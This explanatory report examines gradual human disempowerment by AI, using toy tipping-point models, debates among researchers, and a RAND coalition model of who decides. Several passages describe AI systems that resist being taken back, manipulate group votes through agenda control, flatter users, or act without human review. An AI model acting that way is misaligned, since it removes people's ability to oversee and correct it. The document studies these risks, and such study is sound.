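# Forecasting and monitoring tipping points in human influence over society

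## What a tipping point in human influence means

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through a long series of small, locally sensible handovers to artificial intelligence (AI), without any sudden machine takeover. The term comes from *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues first circulated in January 2025. They argued that the loss could become effectively irreversible, but left open at what thresholds human influence becomes critically compromised and how anyone could measure whether an intervention helps. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) listed both questions as work still to do and added that the field needs a formal framework that clearly defines gradual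 disempowerment.

No one has observed such a threshold in a society. A precise definition therefore matters more than usual, because almost any bad news about AI would fit a loose one.

In this report, human influence is the degree to which what people want and do changes what economies, governments and cultures produce. Disempowerment is the loss of that influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly defines control at the scale of humanity as the collective capacity to set and reset goals. Being able to reset goals is part of what separates delegating a task from losing influence. A town that lets an AI system plan its bus routes, but could take the job back next year, has delegated a task. It has lost influence over its buses only if it could no longer take the job back, or if its objections no longer changed the routes.

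Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people exert influence. Explicit influence comes from deliberate acts, such as voting for a party or choosing one product over another. Implicit influence requires no intention and comes from institutions' dependence on people. A government that relies on workers for taxes and soldiers for defence has reasons to keep both groups reasonably content, regardless of its constitution. A company that needs staff to operate is limited in how far it can depart from what they will accept. AI systems that did the work, generated the tax revenue and defended the country would remove those reasons while leaving elections in place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same possibility as formal authority that persists while effective influence disappears.

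Disempowerment can also be relative or absolute. It is relative when people have less influence over society but stay well off, perhaps better off than ever, and absolute when they can no longer secure basic needs. The distinction is easy to miss in practice because most familiar statistics track welfare, which could rise throughout a relative disempowerment. A single score for "human" influence also doesn't show who holds it. If a few hundred owners of AI companies decided everything, humans would still be in control, but most people would have very little influence.

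### Decline, tipping and irreversibility

Warnings about gradual disempowerment usually include the claims that human influence declines, that the decline has a tipping point, and that the loss is hard to reverse. Each claim needs its own evidence, because influence can decline without a tipping point, and a decline that has one can still be easy to reverse.

Materials science has an example of decline without a tipping point. Engineers model a loaded cable as a bundle of fibres, each of which breaks at a certain stress and passes its load to the rest. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder et al., 2026), a review of how different sciences use these ideas, points out that the outcome depends on how much the fibres differ. If all are alike, the first few breaks can cause the whole bundle to fail. If their strengths vary widely, the strong fibres take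 over the load of the weak ones, and damage accumulates without a single catastrophic threshold. Institutions might resemble either bundle. In a country whose courts, unions, newspapers and local councils fail at very different levels of strain, people could lose influence for decades without passing a tipping point.

A tipping point can be reversible. Water freezes abruptly at a definite temperature and melts again when warmed. A sharp threshold also need not produce a jump. Iron becomes magnetic below a critical temperature, but its magnetisation grows continuously from zero. Krueger and colleagues therefore treat abruptness, irreversibility and advance warning as separate properties. Finding one of them in a system is little evidence about whether it has the others.

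A loss of influence can also be hard to reverse for reasons unrelated to a tipping point in the decline. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much, compared with continuing to use the AI systems, that no institution would rationally choose to do it. The paper leaves open where that threshold lies for any major system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also distinguishes the level of human agency from the permanence of its loss. It scores agency from 0 to 1, and a low score describes only the state at one moment. Disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic means of restoring what they lost.

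### One equation as an illustration

The vocabulary of tipping comes from the mathematics of systems that change over time, and a single equation is enough to define most of it. Let x stand for human influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and let p stand for the pressure on it, for instance from competition that rewards firms and governments for replacing people. Suppose x changes over time at the rate

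dx/dt = x²(1 − x) − px

This is a toy. Nobody has fitted it to data, and a pressure of 0.16 corresponds to no actual year or country.

The term x²(1 − x) represents renewal, in which people use the influence they have to defend it and gain more, as when voters elect a government that protects voting rights. Squaring x makes renewal very weak once little influence remains. This reflects the assumption that forms of influence depend on one another, as a free press and courts each achieve less without the other. The factor 1 − x stops the growth as influence nears its maximum. The term px represents erosion, which removes a constant fraction of the remaining influence.

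Influence comes to rest where renewal and erosion cancel. That always happens at x = 0. Dividing by x gives the other resting points as the solutions of x(1 − x) = p, which are

x = (1 ± √(1 − 4p))/2

At p = 0.16 these are 0.8 and 0.2. If a shock lowers influence from 0.8 to 0.7, renewal, x(1 − x), is 0.21. This exceeds the pressure of 0.16, so influence climbs back to 0.8, which is therefore stable. If influence falls to 0.1, renewal is only 0.09, less than the pressure, and influence keeps falling to zero without any further shock. At this pressure, 0.2 is the point of no return, because influence recovers from a drop that stays above it but not from one that goes below it.

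| Pressure p | Stable level of influence | Point of no return | Stable level if renewal is x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 (about to vanish) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.26 | none above zero | none | 0.74 |

As pressure rises, the stable level falls and the point of no return rises. They meet at p = 0.25, because x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.25. Above that pressure, influence is always lost faster than it renews, and x falls to 0 from any starting level. The tipping point is therefore a level of pressure, 0.25, while the point of no return is a level of remaining influence that changes with the pressure. Writers often treat the two as synonyms, but Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, where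 they call the point of no return the threshold. They also warn that a tipping "point" assumes a single pressure acting on a single quantity. With several pressures, as is surely the case for a whole society, the point becomes a line or surface containing all the combinations of pressures at which the system tips.

At pressures below 0.25 the toy society is bistable, meaning that it has two stable states under the same conditions, one with high influence and one with none, and only its past determines which one it is in. The table also shows that each further drop in the high stable level takes less added pressure. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 takes 0.07 of extra pressure, the next drop of 0.1 takes 0.05, the next 0.03, and the last one before the tipping point only 0.01.

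### How much of this comes from the assumptions

Nearly all of this behavior depends on the square in the renewal term. The last column of the table shows what happens if renewal is x(1 − x) instead. The stable level is then 1 − p, which falls steadily as p rises, with no jump at p = 0.25, and reaches zero only at p = 1. Any remnant of influence regrows as soon as pressure drops below 1 again. Epidemiologists use the same equation for an infection that confers no immunity, with x as the infected share of the population. In both versions, an observer could see influence fall from about 0.9 to somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8, but only in the version with the square would it collapse abruptly if pressure kept rising.

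The squared term has a counterpart in economics. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models how workers and firms lose the ability to handle unfamiliar problems when AI does their searching and diagnosing for them. With one exponent set to 2, as in Battu's benchmark, the model is the toy equation with time measured in different units. Its lower resting point marks what Battu calls a "minimum viable capability". Battu states that this threshold depends on increasing returns, meaning that an hour of practice must build more skill where mentors, routines and prior knowledge already exist. With an exponent between 0 and 1, capability recovers smoothly instead of collapsing. The argument for increasing returns is plausible, but it concerns skill inside organisations, and applying it to citizens' influence on a state needs separate support.

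The toy model also holds pressure fixed while influence collapses, as if nobody reacted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects to this assumption in accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. It argues that the feedback in these accounts only reinforces the danger, although people who lose ground tend to organise. Suppose resistance weakens the pressure in proportion to the influence already lost, so that erosion becomes px² instead of px. The whole expression then reduces to x²(1 − p − x), which has a single stable level, 1 − p, for every pressure below 1, so the cliff at 0.25 disappears. If resistance is weaker than that, or fails once influence is low, some cliff may remain. Whether a tipping point exists therefore depends on how people renew and defend their influence, which data on the decline alone cannot show.

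### Why undoing the cause may not undo the effect

If pressure in the original equation rises from 0.16 to 0.26, just past the tipping point, influence falls gradually. It takes about 53 units of model time to fall from 0.8 to 0.2, and it stays near 0.5 for most of that time because renewal almost keeps pace with erosion there. At a pressure of 0.35, the same fall takes about 11 units.

*Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (Kopp, Shwom and colleagues, 2016) describes this delay in the climate by distinguishing committed change from realised change. For warming of about 2.8°C, it cites a median projected sea-level rise of 0.6 metres by 2100 and an eventual committed rise of about 6.4 metres. Because most people expect a "tipping point" to be quick, Kopp and colleagues would reserve the phrase for cases without a significant lag. A wider sense that includes slow changes is more useful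 for human influence, where the lag could be long and a society could be past its tipping point while most of its institutions still looked healthy.

One advantage of a lag is that it leaves time to reverse the decline. Influence recovers whenever pressure drops below x(1 − x). If a society's influence has slid to 0.5, reducing pressure from 0.26 to 0.24 is enough, because the point of no return is then 0.4 and influence climbs to 0.6. If the society waits until influence has fallen to 0.05, influence keeps falling after the same reduction. It would keep falling even if pressure returned to 0.16, the level at which influence once held steady at 0.8, because the point of no return there is 0.2. Pressure has to fall below 0.0475, less than a fifth of the level that caused the collapse. At x = 0.01 it has to fall below 0.0099. A system shows hysteresis when undoing a change takes a larger reversal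 of pressure than the increase that caused it.

Hysteresis occurs in real ecosystems as well as in equations. Rocha and colleagues report estimates that forest turns into savanna when rainfall drops to about 1,500 millimetres a year, but that savanna turns back into forest only when rainfall rises to about 2,000. Between those levels, either landscape can persist.

The toy society can also recover with pressure still at 0.16 if something lifts influence directly from 0.05 to above 0.2, after which renewal completes the recovery. Battu similarly concludes that after a collapse in skills, reducing AI use may do little unless apprenticeship, protected practice or retraining first rebuilds the lost capacity. It is much less clear what could rebuild political or economic influence, and the people who need it rebuilt have, by assumption, little influence left to make that happen.

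### Rising pressure, shocks and speed

The tipping described so far happens when pressure on a system rises too high. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, a paper on climate dynamics, showed that this is one of three mechanisms. A system can also tip because a random shock pushes it out of its stable state, or because conditions change faster than it can adjust. Each mechanism can cause tipping alone, and real cases can combine them.

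In the toy model, the shock needed to tip the system is the distance between the stable level of influence and the point of no return. At p = 0.16 that distance is 0.6, so a war, a coup or a financial crisis would have to destroy three quarters of existing influence at once. At p = 0.24 the distance is 0.2. A shock of 0.25, from which the society would have recovered at the lower pressure, is then enough to tip it, even though the pressure never reached the tipping point. Anyone looking for the cause afterwards would mainly see the shock and could overlook the rise in pressure that made it large enough.

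Many small disturbances can have the same effect as one large one. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates a population whose members can become dependent on AI, and raises the AI's capability from 0.50 to 0.99 in fifty steps, with fifty runs at each. Human capability stays above 0.8 while AI capability is below 0.80, then falls most steeply at about 0.85. The same model without randomness loses its independent state only when AI capability reaches 1. Chance fluctuations push people into dependence before that point. A tipping point calculated for average conditions can therefore be too optimistic, and for a real society the size of the error would depend on how turbulent the period was.

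Tipping caused by the speed of change is the least intuitive of the three kinds, and the toy equation cannot produce it. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019) explain in *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* that it requires the system's current stable state to lie outside the region from which it would recover under later conditions. For a system with a single changing quantity, this condition is both necessary and sufficient. The toy equation never meets it, because while pressure stays under 0.25, the stable level of influence is always above 0.5 and the point of no return is always below 0.5. Even an instantaneous jump in pressure within that range leaves influence above the point of no return.

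When institutions adapt slowly, the outcome can depend on how fast pressure builds, even if the final pressure and the final institutions are the same. Suppose institutions can eventually neutralise half of any pressure, through new laws or new kinds of representation, but need time to do it. A pressure of 0.4 then settles at an effective 0.2, where influence is stable at about 0.72 and the point of no return is about 0.28. If the pressure builds slowly, adaptation keeps pace and influence does not collapse. If it arrives all at once, the institutions face the full 0.4, well above the tipping point, until they adapt. If influence falls below 0.28 before then, it does not recover even after they have adapted.

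O'Keeffe and Wieczorek found this pattern in a model of plants and grazing animals. They raised the plants' growth rate from 0.75 to 1.35 per day at two different speeds. Faster plant growth should help the grazers, and at the slower speed it did. At twice that speed, the plants grew past the size at which the animals can eat them efficiently, the animals stopped multiplying, the plants grew further, and the herd died out, even though a thriving herd was a possible stable state throughout. Their paper uses "points of no return" in a slightly different sense from the one here, to mean combinations of size and speed of change at which reversing the trend no longer prevents the collapse. It also identifies cases in which the reversal itself triggers a collapse.

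Rapid change can also stop a recovery that is already under way. In the population model in *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect* (Yoshioka, 2026), a population that starts at 0.40 of its maximum, with its point of no return at 0.1, would grow back to full size if conditions held. If the point of no return climbs rapidly to 0.9, it overtakes the population before the recovery is complete, and the population dies out. Yoshioka also applied the model to the membership of Japan's inland fisheries cooperatives between 1963 and 2023 and reproduced its rise and fall. This is far from showing that speed caused the decline, since many equations can produce a curve that rises and then falls, and Yoshioka presents the exercise as a proof of concept. A test on social data would need a long series and an independent measure of how fast the point of no return was moving.

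## Why lost influence might not come back, and the objections

The toy equation assumes that once influence has fallen low, almost nothing remains to renew it, so it stays low. The case for irreversibility in real societies is that losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture may reinforce one another, and that people may lose the means of reversing them along the way.

### Earlier versions of the argument

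In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) called slow disasters of this kind "whimpers". In one of them, evolutionary competition gradually erodes humanity's potential or even its core values. This might take a long time, but early choices could decide whether it happens at all, because it could be difficult or impossible to stop once it began.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tied the idea to machine learning. He noted that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. He argued that AI would widen this gap. People could correct the measures for a while, but eventually this would become too complex for them, and they would hand it to systems that also pursue something measurable. Christiano did not expect a definite moment when everyone agrees that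 things have gone wrong.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis gives thresholds a larger role. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with smaller harms, usually treated as ethical or social problems, that add up until they pass critical thresholds. These harms weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In the toy model's terms, rising pressure reduces the shock needed to tip the system, whereas Christiano's slow version needs no shock.

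*The date of AI Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) defines the point of no return as the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. In the toy model, it is a level of influence rather than a date. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy, and so much money comes to depend on them that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. The point of no return has then passed, even though no AI system rules anything at that moment.

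Economic statistics might not reveal a point of no return. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo pointed out that growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850, while European powers already ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700. He warned against relying heavily on this analogy, and allowed that the point of no return could also come during or after an acceleration in growth. Anyone counting forts and harbours would have noticed the conquests, so the example mainly shows the danger of watching the wrong indicator.

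### From wages to political voice

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025, first version) traces a chain from wages through taxes to political voice. Suppose an invented country has an output of 100, of which 60 goes to wages, roughly the share the paper reports for the United States. The state taxes all income at 25%, so it collects 25, of which 15 comes from wages, and workers keep 45. Now suppose AI triples output to 300 while wages fall to 20. The state collects 75, only 5 of it from wages. It can pay workers 45 in benefits and still have 30 left for everything else, compared with 25 before. Together with the 15 they keep from wages, workers end up with 60, a third more than before.

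Their bargaining position has nevertheless reversed. A general strike would once have cut off 60% of state revenue directly, and probably much of the rest as offices and factories stopped. Now it would cost the state a fifteenth of its revenue. The state could cut off three quarters of the workers' income by ending the benefit. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because redistribution repairs the economic loss by making citizens depend on the state just as the state's reasons to look after them weaken. The government then risks less by ignoring voters or restricting their rights.

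The arithmetic doesn't show whether governments listen less to people whose taxes they don't need. States funded mainly by oil are the usual evidence that they do. Pensioners are an apparent counterexample, since many live largely on public transfers and politicians still court them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, in states that depend on those workers, so their influence might not survive in a country that didn't need anyone's work.

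In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) disputes an earlier step in the argument, pointing out that income that stops going to workers still has to go to someone. If AI systems earn no wages, it goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition among AI workers that anyone can copy may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. Davidson concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital. Ownership would therefore protect humanity's total share of the economy without protecting most people's individual shares.

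In a reply below Davidson's essay, Kulveit argued that owners can fail to keep up with radical economic change. The paper's example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. He added that property rights depend on a state willing to enforce them. Davidson answered that they already depend on it completely. That is true, but if the state takes people's savings, only those who can work have an income to fall back on.

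Davidson also suggests a way to lighten the burden on the state. It could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. This would improve on the invented country because people's income would no longer depend on a new political decision every year. The state could still seize the assets, though, and their owners would have little leverage to stop it.

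Votes have a similar weakness, because people can keep formal authority after they lose real power. Kulveit gives the example of the British monarch, who no longer controls the taxes that officials still collect in the monarch's name. Another participant in the discussion objected that English kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I was executed after a rebellion and James II was overthrown. The monarchy still shows that formal authority can remain after power is lost, but it is poor evidence that this happens without anyone noticing.

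### How losses spread

If one part of society stops serving people, others might correct it, as when governments regulate companies or public opinion changes governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these parts can just as easily make each other worse. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and each success would bring in more money for the next campaign. Protective measures can also backfire. A state that regulates AI-generated media to protect its citizens gains power over what they read. If it instead gives voters more direct control, anyone who can manipulate voters also gains power.

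Davidson expects human spending to limit harmful culture. In his view, AI systems may produce most of the news and entertainment, but people with money will decide what succeeds, and those who avoid harmful content will visibly do better and attract imitators. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what people want to buy, and that social media accounts run by people with almost no money already influence very rich people. Both agree that ideologies that made their followers unable to work or survive used to lose out to others, and that this limit would weaken if AI could do the work and spread the ideas.

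Feedback makes a loss larger but doesn't always create a tipping point. Suppose each point of economic influence that people lose leads to the loss of half a point of political influence, and each political point lost leads to the loss of half an economic point. An initial economic loss of 10 points then grows to about 13 and stops, with a political loss of about 7. If both effects are 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same initial loss grows to about 53 points. If the two effects multiplied together are 1 or more, the loss keeps growing until something else stops it. Below 1, the loss levels off, and undoing the initial loss also undoes everything that followed. Nobody has measured these effects for a whole society.

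Feedback can preserve human influence as well as erode it. In the discussion of his essay, Davidson asked why an economy, a state and a culture that start out serving people reasonably well would not keep one another that way. Any answer has to assume that AI reduces the need for people in all three at once, and that competition rewards whoever relies on people less. If that assumption is wrong, the same feedback could protect human influence.

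### Losing the means to reverse course

Skill is the most familiar of the things people would need to reverse a loss of influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes institutions that come to treat human deliberation as a burden and delegate more decisions, until people can no longer make those decisions well enough to contest the results. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of officials who don't understand the AI systems running public services well enough to change them.

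The overview also imagines a company board that overrules its AI, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The directors still have the authority to overrule the AI, but they have lost standing because doing so now looks reckless. Davidson thinks it could often be reckless, and compares human decision-making in that world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

Bargaining power comes from what people can withhold or disrupt. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders, and crowds can make a country ungovernable. Automated workplaces and security forces would weaken all three. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people might eventually be unable to take back what they have handed over to AI, because they would have no alternative to the automated system and because the system could stop them.

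Skill is probably the easiest of these to restore, because a society can retrain surgeons or civil servants if it is willing to pay and wait. Lost bargaining power is the strongest reason to expect irreversibility, since training cannot make people needed again. It is also the reason with the least direct evidence, because every government so far has needed people, at least to staff its police.

Davidson replies that people would have excellent advice. If researchers solve alignment (making AI systems do what their developers or users intend), leaders could ask truthful, superhuman AI advisers where events were heading and learn of their own coming disempowerment in time to prevent it. He acknowledges that this could fail because customers and governments may prefer AI that flatters them, and companies may stop offering systems whose warnings make them look bad. He still thinks the market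 is unlikely to suppress such warnings altogether.

Advice can also weaken the person who takes it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares what a person could originally have achieved without an AI adviser with how well the outcome of having one serves that person's original goals. Under the model's assumptions, people can secure less by their own choices as the adviser's influence over them grows, even if their goals stay the same. An outside cap on that influence limits this part of the loss, and a benevolent adviser offsets some of it. This is a mathematical result about an idealised person, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it would be.

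A warning is useful only if people can act on it, and leaders of rival states might all foresee the danger and still fail to agree on who should give up what. Davidson expects them to reach agreement, since there are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. But he notes that checking whether a rival's AI will keep an agreement could require access to the AI's code and training data, which the rival may refuse.

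Davidson also argues that a slow process leaves time to understand the problem and respond, so much of the work can wait. In Christiano's scenario, however, people are getting richer while they lose control, experts disagree about whether anything is wrong, and countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. If Kokotajlo is right, the period for effective action could also end before the harm is obvious. These arguments don't show that societies would respond too late. That depends on whether resistance grows faster than bargaining power declines. Jedlička's objection that people whose position worsens tend to organise depends on the same question.

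Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, doubted that a partial loss of influence could last. If AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would use them to build better-aligned ones and reverse most of the earlier damage. If people could no longer reverse the damage, the loss would become almost total. Shulman meant this as a doubt about slow decline, but he was describing a bistable system. If he is right, there is a point of no return between the two outcomes.

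### Whether a few people would stay in control

Davidson accepts that economic and political competition could disempower most people, but expects a small group of officials, executives and owners to keep control. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans with alignment solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He argues that the few dozen people who lead the dominant states and AI companies would have strong reasons not to compete themselves out of power.

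Kulveit disputes that such people are really in charge. He expects the AI systems of a state or company to serve the institution, and thinks the person at the top is often closer to its servant than its master. Davidson asked why leaders would not notice this and change the systems' goals.

Falling wages and unresponsive governments fit both accounts. A better test is whether leaders can enforce an order that the institution has strong incentives to resist. If a president can still shut down the AI system that runs a ministry, power has become concentrated. If the order fails, or the consequences would be too severe for any president to give it, the people at the top have lost influence too. This difference matters for reversibility because a small ruling group could choose to share power again, though everyone else would have no influence over that choice.

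### What evidence would bear on the argument

Most steps in the argument are empirical, at least in principle.

| Step | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI removes institutions' need for people | Output, revenue and security hold up as human work declines | New tasks keep people essential even with very capable AI |
| People who are needed less have less political voice | Governments respond less to citizens whose taxes and labour they can do without | Citizens living on transfers keep as much influence as taxpayers |
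| Losses spread between economy, state and culture | A setback in one area reliably causes setbacks in the others | Courts, voters or regulators usually contain the setback |
| People lose the ability to take tasks back | Organisations cannot resume the work even with time to retrain | They resume it at a reasonable cost |
| The loss outlasts its cause | Influence stays low after the pressure falls | Influence recovers when the pressure falls |

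Figures on AI adoption are weak evidence for any of these steps. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who have AI write all their code are not necessarily disempowered, and many would see it as valuable help. It suggests combining usage figures with interviews and other social research. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, likewise count deference to AI as disempowering only when it has further effects, such as distorting people's view of reality or leading them to value judgements that are not authentically their own. They regard the disempowerment of whole societies as more permanent and structural, so findings about individual users are little help in judging whether a state still needs its citizens.

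Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to well-aligned AI that makes better decisions than people. Collins (2026) notes in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* that research since the 1950s has found statistical prediction outperforming human judgement in some fields. Data can't settle whether people should ever give up the ability to take such decisions back in exchange for better results, because the answer also depends on values.

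### An old trend or a break with the past

Some critics see little new in gradual disempowerment. They argue that companies already ignore laws, a few people already hold much of the power, and even a majority of citizens could not be sure of getting a particular data centre closed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also finds that people could lose control of what they care about long before AI became a concern, and that this does not require superintelligent AI.

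Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI able to do nearly all human work would, for the first time, end institutions' dependence on people. Earlier machines either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks, and people moved to other work. Labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century. Even brutal regimes depended on people, and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. Jedlička points out that this account, like Kasirzadeh's, assumes uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while institutions still needed people for much of their work, that dependence would still limit how far they could neglect people's needs.

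Both views could be right at different times, with AI continuing an old trend until institutions can do without most people and breaking with it afterwards. The long stability of the labour share and past recoveries of lost rights are not evidence against this, because both come from a time when institutions still needed most people. The closest available tests are partial cases in which a government came to need one group less, for example because oil revenue replaced taxes or machines replaced soldiers.

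## A model of who decides, counting humans and AIs

It is easier to ask who could settle a particular decision than to observe directly whether a state or a company still needs people. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, an American research organisation, use that question to measure people's collective capacity to shape outcomes. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, and allows AI systems to be members of the group.

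A decisive coalition is a set of decision-makers who can settle an outcome whatever the others want. It is minimal if every member is necessary. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any four members form a decisive coalition, but not a minimal one, because three would be enough. There are ten ways to pick three members out of five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking three metrics to find the point beyond which a shift in decision-making power could become irreversible. The distribution of decisive coalitions describes which groups can settle which choices. Minimal coalition size is the number of members who have to agree. Composition is the mix of humans and AIs in the minimal coalitions.

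### A committee that takes on AI members

Suppose the committee keeps majority rule but replaces its human members with AI systems one seat at a time. Its ten minimal coalitions then change as follows.

| AI members | All human | One AI | Two AIs | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

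The smallest winning coalition has three members in every row, so the change shows only in who those members can be. The step from two AI members to three matters most. With two AIs, the three humans can still outvote them if they all agree, including on whether to remove the AIs. With three, the two humans need at least one AI's vote to pass anything, and the AIs can decide everything without a human vote.

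Moon and Boudreaux expect their metrics to help detect nonlinear acceleration. In this committee, how fast the loss seems to happen depends on what one counts. The number of all-human coalitions falls by six, then three, then one, so the decline seems to slow. The number of all-AI coalitions stays at zero and then rises to one, four and ten, so the loss seems to accelerate. The average number of humans per coalition falls by 0.6 each time. All three patterns result from the same steady replacement of one member after another. Acceleration in such a count is therefore not evidence of a tipping point, and this committee doesn't have one, because nothing in it makes one replacement lead to the next. If an outside body appoints the members, it can give a seat back to a human and restore the previous row.

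The rules can still make the change hard to undo. Suppose appointing an AI member takes three votes but removing one takes four. Once the committee has two AI members, the three humans still have a majority and can win every ordinary vote, but they can no longer remove either AI by themselves.

### Fewer people, or more machines

Moon and Boudreaux distinguish "AI enfranchisement", in which AI votes replace human votes, from "human disenfranchisement", in which fewer people take part in decisions. If software takes over so much of the committee's work that the committee shrinks to three human members, two of them are enough for a majority. Minimal coalition size drops from three to two, and the number of minimal coalitions from ten to three. Every coalition is still entirely human, so here the change shows up in the coalitions' size rather than their composition.

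*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes that an AI agent might bring about on a computer system, such as deleting a file outside its workspace. For working software, it identifies each outcome's minimal coalitions, the smallest combinations of participants that could achieve it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has one mode in which the human user reviews requests and another in which a second AI does. In both modes, 597 of the outcomes were possible and 279 of those required two participants. Coalition sizes were therefore the same, but no coalition in the second mode included a human. In Gemini CLI, a different coding agent, turning on an AI reviewer increased the average coalition size by almost one in most modes without requiring the user's approval for any more outcomes.

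These counts were possible because software enforces the rules. Software also enforces the rules in some organisations that run on a blockchain, where members vote with tokens. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) cites research on four large ones in which the three or four biggest token holders could together decide almost every vote. A ministry's real decision rules are much harder to establish, since they include who drafts the papers and whose objections people take seriously.

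Counting seats also assumes that AI members vote independently. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few models may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. If two members of the committee run on the same model and always vote alike, they act as one member with two votes. If each independent vote is a coin flip, a given human's vote then decides the result in a quarter of cases, compared with three eighths when all five members vote independently. If three members run on the same model and always vote alike, their votes decide every result. The committee still has ten minimal coalitions when counted by seats, nine of which include a human, but only one when counted by model, and it includes no human.

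### Choosing what people choose from

The third mechanism in the RAND model is AI agenda control, in which an AI has no vote but shapes which options reach the people who vote. Suppose five humans decide by majority, and an AI first cuts ten options to three. An analyst who looks only at the vote would find all three metrics unchanged, with ten minimal coalitions of three humans each. Yet even a unanimous committee can't adopt any of the seven options the AI removed. In the 2026 RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux called agenda control practically invisible, because people wouldn't know about the options an AI had excluded.

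The metrics do change if the analyst starts from the original ten options and counts the AI as a participant. An option then needs three human votes and a place on the AI's list, so each minimal coalition has four members, one of them an AI. Judged by coalition size alone, this would look like broader participation. If a majority of the committee can add options to the list, the AI is no longer necessary and the minimal coalition returns to three members, but only for options that someone on the committee thinks of.

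An AI that knows the members' preferences can go further. Suppose it has narrowed the choice to A, B and C and picks which two go to a final vote. Two of the five members rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. The AI can therefore produce any of the three results by choosing the pair, even though humans cast all the votes.

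An AI can narrow people's choices even without goals of its own. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes a toy simulation in which an AI suggests actions to a person and also influences how much each action is worth. The AI removes all options except those most likely to win the person's approval. The person keeps a range of options when the simulation limits how far the AI can reduce the value of any one of them. A satisfaction survey would probably miss the narrowing, since people like the options that remain.

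### The end state and Arrow's theorem

Moon and Boudreaux use their model to derive a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They treat this state as the point of irreversibility and propose measuring how far a society is from it.

The end state resembles the dictatorship in a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. In the example with A, B and C, majority voting ranks the options in a circle. Arrow asked whether any other rule could rank three or more options consistently, whatever the members' preferences. He required that if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too, and that the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how its members rank those two. He proved that in a finite group, any rule that meets these conditions makes one member a dictator, whose preference between any two options always prevails.

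Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, recast this result in terms of decisive coalitions. As *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters and reverse mathematics* explains, they proved that under Arrow's conditions these coalitions form an ultrafilter. This means that an empty group is never decisive, a decisive coalition stays decisive when it gains members, and the members shared by any two decisive coalitions are also decisive. It also means that whenever the whole group splits into two camps, exactly one is decisive.

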